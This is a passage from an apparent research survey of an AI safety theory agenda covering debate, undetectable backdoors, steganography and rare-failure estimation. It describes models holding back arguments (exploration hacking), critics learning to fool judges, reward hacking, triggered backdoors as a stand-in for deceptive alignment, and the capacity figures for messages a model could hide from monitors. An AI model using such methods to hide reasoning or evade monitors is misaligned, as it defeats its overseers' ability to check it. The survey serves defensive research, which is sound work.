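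Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game in which, at equilibrium, the model does not exploit its free choices, so that they are effectively random with respect to any hidden goal it could pursue. One could test this by taking a model that has learned to write code with security holes, training it on the game and checking whether the holes become rarer.

Debate leaves similar freedom because, as Holland and colleagues point out, a correct verdict does not limit what else the debate conveys to the judge.

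### From equilibrium to training

Training may not produce debaters who play as well as the theorems assume. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model holds back its best arguments. If it makes a certain argument in only one debate in a million, that argument has about a 10% chance of appearing in a training run of 100,000 debates.

The agenda suggests letting debaters extend answers that are correct but not the best, so that one debater could gain from what the other holds back. According to *Can we trust the judge*, Buhl and colleagues, who wrote AISI's safety case sketch for debate, suggest training Bob against a fixed Alice to find flaws that a human judge might miss. But Bob learns the same way Alice does, so he could also hold back.

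An honest debater that has to learn how the judge decides may also fail. The usual theory assumes that debaters already know this, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* has them learn from the judge's verdicts, without seeing the true answers. The paper argues that AI's advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world than from raw computation.

In one of its examples, the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and the proposer gives an answer and one of two code words. The judge always rules correctly if the code word is right, and otherwise repeats whatever the responder says. Suppose the responder always agrees with the proposer. There is a one in four chance that the proposer starts with both the wrong answer and the wrong code word, in which case it wins every round and gets no signal that its answer is wrong.

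The usual objective of minimising worst-case losses does not rule out this responder. In the worst case the proposer always has an unbeatable argument, so every responder loses every round and all count as equally good. The paper instead counts only the losses that the responder could have avoided. This gives the responder a reason to object, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from at least a quarter of all rounds to at most 1.5 in total.

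In another example, opponents with this improved objective can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. The paper therefore suggests exploring cooperative training. However, its cooperative debaters both have the objective of getting the answer right, and debate is meant to get good answers from systems that may not have that objective.

In this model, each wrong verdict from the judge can lead to many mistakes by the learner. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperative learner makes with a perfect judge, a quantity the paper calls the *debate learning dimension*. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes on the order of k × d mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A standard learner that sees the correct labels, except for 100 corrupted ones,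 would make about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term. A small amount of human error could therefore lead to a much higher error rate in the trained system.

### Doing without the second debater

The agenda also includes questions about *prover-verifier games*, in which a weak but trusted verifier learns to solve tasks with the help of a strong prover it does not trust. Using a single prover avoids having to train two evenly matched opponents, but *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof that this approach cannot work for some computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

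The paper's protocols for robust computations avoid this by spot-checking. Suppose a review of a long contract needs 10,000 human judgments, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 1% of them were wrong. The prover lists all the questions with the answers it says a person would give. If the prover's conclusion is false, more than 100 of the answers must be wrong, and checking 500 at random finds at least one wrong answer more than 99% of the time.

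The prover commits to the list at the start by sending a checksum, a short summary that the rest of the list has to match, so that it cannot change the list once it knows which entries the verifier will check. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so the prover also has to show that it asked the right questions. The verifier checks this level by level. In the version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, the number of human answers needed grows with the number of levels. If the prover has only polynomial time, cryptography removes this growth.

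These theorems do not show how to train a prover to produce such proofs, which is the agenda's first question about prover-verifier games. They still assume that the oracle's answers are the ones that matter.

### Experiments with AI judges

Using debate as the training signal will often require an AI judge in place of a human one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic improves such a judge's verdicts. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers, and five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model proposed a solution, and a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with it. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its solution without a critic.

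The critic helped in three of the five pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from better recognition of incorrect solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal did not improve the score.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims instead of checking them. In one of these pairings, the researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings.

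Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and trained a model through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used competition-style mathematics problems and a weaker judge that did not change during training. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

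In early runs, however, the incentives alone did not produce good play. The critic learned to fool the judge, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, although these also keep the critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions.

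### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes admired the technical work behind prover-estimator debate but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because the protocol still cannot distinguish them from long honest arguments.

Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because an honest debater can usually find a compact, stable argument. Alternatively, someone may find a protocol that can detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. In the RSA-2048 example, such a protocol would distinguish the proof that the primality test works, whose steps mathematicians can quickly check, from the false claim about factors. The October protocol does not make this distinction either.

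Barnes was therefore more enthusiastic about experiments, and work combining them with theory, than about pure theory. Irving agreed, saying that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments and that AISI hoped to see more studies with human participants and better datasets. Pfau questioned her verdict on the theorem. He thought many people should change their view significantly if obfuscation now threatens only an honest debater's ability to win and no longer lets a liar win. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem for honest debaters.

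Barnes also wants a higher standard for experiments. She wants well-trained human judges to engage deeply with each debate, and she would ask "did it get the correct answer with very high reliability" rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a significant margin. By that standard, 57.6% accuracy after a debate is a poor result, even though the improvement is significant. The experiments by Carro, Elasky and Kenton and their colleagues also do not test debate against deliberately obfuscated arguments, so they leave most of her objection unanswered.

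Pfau suggested a dataset that would come closer. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau did not know what would count as independent evidence for such a question.

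## What can be proved about hidden behaviour in trained models

In debate, a judge evaluates the answers a model gives, but a model with a backdoor can answer well until it receives the trigger. Both agenda sections therefore cover the conditions under which a defender can detect, block or remove a backdoor.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model does well on every past application the bank tries, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to alter a few digits of an application so that the model approves it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example and proves that the bank may have no feasible way to detect this backdoor.

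If the bank can only feed in applications and read the verdicts, it cannot feasibly find even one on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one. This holds for any model, provided that secure digital signatures exist. (A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.)

In a second result, the bank has the model's full description and its training data. For two kinds of shallow network, there is still no efficient test that can tell a backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. One kind uses cosine functions, and the proof assumes it is hard to find a certain hidden periodic pattern in noisy data, a problem called continuous learning with errors. The other uses ReLUs, a standard component of neural networks, and the proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables,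 a problem called sparse PCA.

UK AISI asks for a more general method that does not need the cosine network's special structure. The ReLU result partly meets this request, but neither proof covers the deep networks behind language models. UK AISI also asks whether further training removes backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive it, but leave the question open for the other kind.

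These results hold only as long as their hardness assumptions do. Continuous learning with errors is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A fast algorithm for those problems would undo the proof for cosine networks but not the one for ReLU networks. The signature result is more secure because signatures can use any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An attack on a single scheme such as RSA would therefore not refute it.

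### The defendability game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, give the defender an easier task. The defender only has to decide whether a given input is the trigger, not whether the model has a backdoor. A class of functions is *defendable* if some defender wins the following game with high probability.

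1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description and must say which case it is.

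The trigger has to be chosen at random and after f, because otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look identical. Take the class of functions that return "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger first, it could choose an f that returns "yes" on the trigger and an f* that returns "yes" on another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function with one random "yes" and an input that gets a "no", and could only guess. When f is chosen first, the trigger is almost certainly a "no" input for f, so f* has to return "yes" on it. The defender then wins by rejecting any input that gets a "yes".

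For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to one half. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a billion, this chance is on the order of one in a million.

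The defender does this by voting. It uses the function it received to label many small random samples, learns a new function from each sample, and evaluates each new function on the suspicious input. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered input, so most votes reflect the honest function. If the majority vote differs from the received function's output, the defender rejects.

### Defending without learning

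This voting method may need exponential time because learning can be slow. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. The user sets two tolerances, and if both are 1%, at least 99% of runs must produce a rule that is right on at least 99% of new inputs from the same source. The running time may grow only polynomially as the tolerances shrink.

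Every efficiently learnable class can also be defended efficiently, by voting. Some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, but the known example is an artificial class of random functions. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a valid f*. The agenda's central question about backdoors is whether a *natural* class can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

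The question matters because backdoors are a stand-in for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. Ordinary learning would have produced that behaviour, so Christiano and colleagues find it unsatisfying to rely on more learning to catch it. They would prefer a defence based on how the model reaches its answers.

There is a defence for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until they reach an answer at a "leaf". The defender rejects any input that takes too many questions. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the backdoor may affect at most one input in 2⁶⁰. A leaf reached after k questions receives a fraction 1/2ᵏ of all inputs. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, so the trigger must take at least 60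 questions across the two trees. In the honest tree, a random input has less than a one in a million chance of needing 30 or more. The trigger therefore almost always takes more than 30 questions in the backdoored tree, and a limit of 30 catches it.

This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, which is faster than any learning algorithm. But it does not answer the agenda's question, because when the paper appeared, nobody knew whether small decision trees could be learned efficiently from random examples.

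Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas as a candidate. Formulas are not efficiently learnable if cube roots are hard to compute in the arithmetic that RSA uses, but it is unclear whether they can be defended against backdoors. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats one natural defence, which is to look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. The formula has a backdoor on a single input, yet when it is run on random inputs, every gate receives each combination at least one time in eight.

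The class of all polynomial-size circuits is too rich to defend. The proof assumes one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit scrambled in this way, though it may well produce something else that nobody can read. A record of the training might help, since in the proof's example a defender who knew the key used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger.

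Attackers who can tamper only with training labels are weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that such an attack works only if the model learns a rule for recognising triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. Kaneko tested an easily learned secret rule and a cryptographically hard one on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacker and defender both succeeded with the easy rule and both failed with the hard one.

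The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone facing an unknown backdoor lacks. It also does not cover the 2022 backdoors or ARC's circuits, where the attacker controls more than the labels.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, much as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

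Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a weighted sum of the numbers in the input x, in arithmetic that wraps round like a clock. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. A defender who wants the answer for x, which may be a trigger, picks r at random, asks the model about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a uniformly random input, so if the backdoor affects 1% of inputs, the chance that it spoils at least one of the two answers is at most 2%. After 15 repetitions with fresh values of r, the majority answer is wrong less than one time in a billion, though the defender never learns whether the model has a backdoor.

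Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for data whose true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial. For another family, which includes shallow decision trees, they show how to produce an entire clean model. The defender only needs to query the suspect model and assumes nothing about how its supplier built it. But someone has to know that the true labels have one of these forms, and nobody has such a description of good answers to ordinary questions.

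In ARC's game, the attacker chooses the honest function but the trigger is random, whereas here the attacker cannot choose the true labels but may choose the trigger. The goal also differs, because the cleaned answer must be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but need not match an honest model's output on that input.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves a related result about inputs designed to fool a model, rather than planted backdoors. It constructs a task with many valid answers on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The extra computation grows roughly as the square root of the training computation, so a trillion training steps would require about a million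 extra steps, times a polynomial factor. The result depends on several cryptographic assumptions and the task is artificial, but it suggests that a defender should not put all its effort into cleaning a model before release.

### Small circuits and bad contexts

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, may give people only an outline of a model. UK AISI proposes to treat this outline as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. In the loan example, people might learn that the model approves an application if one component classifies the income as sufficient and another classifies the documents as genuine, without knowing how either component works. Similar theoretical models have been useful in research on privacy and fairness. Bob's strategy in prover-estimator debate is also a circuit of this kind.

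Encryption usually needs large circuits, so UK AISI asks whether backdoors are still hard to detect when the top-level circuit is small. An attacker might move the encryption into a component that nobody understands, so a useful theorem would probably have to limit what such components can do.

UK AISI would apply the model to *eliciting bad contexts*, which Irving and co-authors posed in 2025. The problem is whether an AI system contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. Developers could then add those situations to training, which would reduce the gap between training and real use.

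This cannot work in every case. The bank's loan model, for example, recognises doctored applications, but nobody without the key can feasibly produce one. A small top-level circuit would help with part of the task. If it makes 20 yes-or-no calls to its components, there are only about a million combinations of answers, and a computer can check which ones lead to bad behaviour. Someone would still have to find a realistic input that produces one of those combinations. UK AISI asks for a setting where finding such an input is possible but not trivial. It also asks whether *susceptibilities*, a tool from singular learning theory, could show what change in the training data would bring out a given behaviour.

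### How much ordinary text can hide

A model could also hide information in what it writes, either for another AI system or for its own later use. This is called steganography, and it would undermine any safety method that relies on reading a model's reasoning. In experiments, models have developed ciphers without being told to.

UK AISI points to theoretical work by the cryptographer Christian Cachin, who compares two probability distributions to measure how well a message is hidden. Let C(x) be the probability of a text x when nothing is hidden, and S(x) its probability when a message is hidden. The relative entropy between C and S is the sum, over all texts, of C(x) log₂(C(x)/S(x)). A scheme for hiding messages is ε-secure if the relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

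Suppose a writer normally chooses "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30%. To send a secret string of random-looking bits, the writer uses "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, so each word now appears half the time. The relative entropy between the normal and altered distributions is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5), or about 0.12 bits. A monitor who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least 2^(−0.12), or 92%, of hidden messages after seeing one such choice. After 100 independent choices, the relative entropy is about 12 bits, and the minimum miss rate falls to about one in 3,700.

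A more careful writer can keep the 70–30 split and be perfectly secure, but then each choice carries at most 0.88 bits instead of one. In general, a perfectly hidden message cannot contain more bits than the entropy of the ordinary text, which measures how unpredictable that text is. If each of a model's word choices had one bit of entropy, a 500-word answer could hide at most 500 bits, or about 62 characters of plain text.

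It is hard to define "ordinary" text in natural language. A monitor can read the exact probability of each word from a language model, but that model may already be hiding something. UK AISI also asks what models can do in practice, since cryptographically strong steganography usually requires deeper computation than a language model performs for each word. It is unclear whether a network could learn such a scheme or whether training would reward it.

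Paraphrasing is one defence. If a trusted system redraws every choice between "big" and "large" at random, no message hidden in those choices survives. Light rewording is much less effective. If the two words are equally common and the paraphraser swaps each one with a probability of 10%, a sender who uses error-correcting codes can still send about 0.53 bits per choice. Paraphrasing also keeps the meaning, so a model that picks one of 16 equally good examples can still send four bits. Exploitable search uses this same freedom to choose among equally good options.

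Monitors may also get weak signals. For example, a model asked to translate its hidden message may sometimes do so but often invent one. Suppose one text in 1,000 hides something, and a test flags half of the texts that do and 1% of the texts that don't. Only about one flag in 21 is correct. Repeating the test helps only if its mistakes are independent, and UK AISI asks for reliable ways to filter out these mistakes.

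### Coincidences and explanations

No test on samples can rule out a sufficiently rare trigger, and full proofs about large networks may be infeasible. Heuristic arguments would fall between testing and proof, and mathematicians already use them. For example, nobody has proved that all digits are equally common in π, but most mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for any digit to be favoured. The mathematician Timothy Gowers generalised this into the principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

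*A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, Alignment Research Center, 2025) restates the principle for reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit that takes and returns 3n bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such cases. The probability of none is roughly one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the final zeros into ones. The paper conjectures that every circuit with property P has it for a reason that a computer can check.

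Precisely, it states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

V may wrongly accept some circuits without the property, so an explanation is weaker than a proof. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever proposed solutions to a problem are easy to check, there is also a short proof when no solution exists.

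The conjecture appears to be open, and it would be hard to prove or refute. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so refuting it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Neyman suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nothing rules out a circuit that has property P by chance. UK AISI's request for a proof may therefore be too ambitious. Finding a specific V that seems to work would be a more realistic goal, and that V would provide a formal language for heuristic arguments. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

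*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) is a step towards extending the conjecture from circuits to neural networks. Dunbar and Aaronson look for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, because only then would it be a real coincidence for a network never to produce a certain kind of output. They find that very wide networks have this property exactly when the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. A standard ReLU does not average zero, but it can be shifted so that it does. They argue that if the conjecture is true, rare behaviour leaves structure that interpretability tools could detect. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and some of them are probably inside AI models.

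### Estimating rare failures without samples

The agenda also includes estimating the probability of rare events, which is now the focus of ARC's work. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) propose the *matching sampling principle*, according to which, for any computation on random inputs, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of compute.

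"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) explains it as a requirement that the method never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A backdoored model exploits that assumption. ARC hopes to track structure as training adds it to a model, use this to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce that estimate.

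The best results so far are for random, untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a description of the inputs' distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. The description consists of averages, correlations and higher-order terms that measure departures from a bell curve. For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the method provably reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

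Those tests used inputs drawn from a simple bell curve. Winer lists what a real application would still need, including a way to handle the inputs that chatbots receive and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

ARC also hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal condition. The squared error from t random samples shrinks like 1/t, so its sum over all t grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic method always does slightly better, enough to make this sum finite. AI systems could then have searched for methods that meet the condition.

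An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which ARC verified with the proof checker Lean. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that the counterexample disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, but does not refute the matching sampling principle. Another weakness of the condition is that some methods based on well-spaced samples satisfy it without being mechanistic in any sense. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture and now considers that a mistake, because it was predictable that AI would soon have a good chance of settling such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, including the question of what "mechanistic" should mean.
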